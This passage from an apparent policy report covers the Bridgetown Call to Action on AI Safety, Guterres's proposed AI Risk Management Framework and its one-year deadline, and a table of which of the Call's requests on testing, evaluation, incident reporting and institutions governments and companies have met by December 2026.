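The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power. These ideas support the Call's request for access to expertise in every region, but they will need donors. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wanted AI to spread faster in the Global South, even though he thought it was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". Faster adoption would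 bring the benefits sooner, but it would also leave more countries dependent on models they cannot test.

#### Guterres's one-year goal

At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop it within a year, so by about November 2027. The framework would include common approaches to testing, shared safety measures and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not implement these alone.

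The list covers most of what the Call's leaders ask of companies and governments, and it comes with a deadline, which the Call lacks. The proposal is much weaker on institutions. Gill said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as a framework that countries could use to build national safety systems. Guterres wants credible, independent oversight behind it, but he has not said who would provide this or whether they could see inside a company. The framework might lead to an institution, or governments might treat it as a substitute for one.

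A year is probably enough for a non-binding text. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, then took 11 months to settle the terms. Testing standards are harder, because governments would have to agree on technical methods that evaluators still dispute. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to put into a deadline that someone else set.

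### Resolutions, negotiations and laws

None of these meetings produced a General Assembly resolution, a mandate to negotiate an institution, or a law in a signatory country that requires testing. When Gill described the momentum before Bridgetown, he cited the September Call and the Paris Call but no resolution, which he would surely have mentioned if the Assembly had adopted one. Three days later Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions, so his framework did not yet have a negotiating mandate. The Assembly usually adopts many of its resolutions in December, and Norway or Finland could still propose one.

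National laws are harder to be certain about, because a parliament in one of the 32 signatory states could have passed a testing rule without attracting much attention abroad. No signatory is reported to have announced one in Paris or Bridgetown. The strongest testing law in any signatory state, the EU's AI Act, was in force before the Call, so it was not a response to it.

Companies have made the most substantial change in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators into their offices under their own agreements, though Amodei and Altman had promised such access before Støre and Stubb published anything.

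| Request in the Call | Action by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test models before deployment | Paris signatories promised to follow national safety standards and to be able to shut models down | New laws that require testing; a duty to hold back a model that fails |
| Companies accept independent evaluation | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators; Paris signatories promised support "where appropriate" | A legal right of access; Google's and Meta's signatures; enough evaluators |
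| Governments coordinate standards | Paris signatories committed to a common framework; Guterres asked for a global one within a year | The standards themselves |
| Governments share incident reports | Paris signatories agreed to study a new mechanism; the United States and China announced a channel of their own | A common definition, deadlines and a duty to warn the country affected |
| Governments give all regions access to expertise | Britain and Norway agreed to share testing practices; participants at Bridgetown appealed for investment | Money, trained staff and access to confidential results |
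| UN members explore an institution | Guterres proposed a framework with independent oversight | A resolution, a negotiating mandate and a decision on what the institution would do |
| The institution enables verification and convenes states | The French and Dutch versions of the Paris Call list verification as urgent | An agreed method, a capability threshold and someone with the authority to call a meeting |
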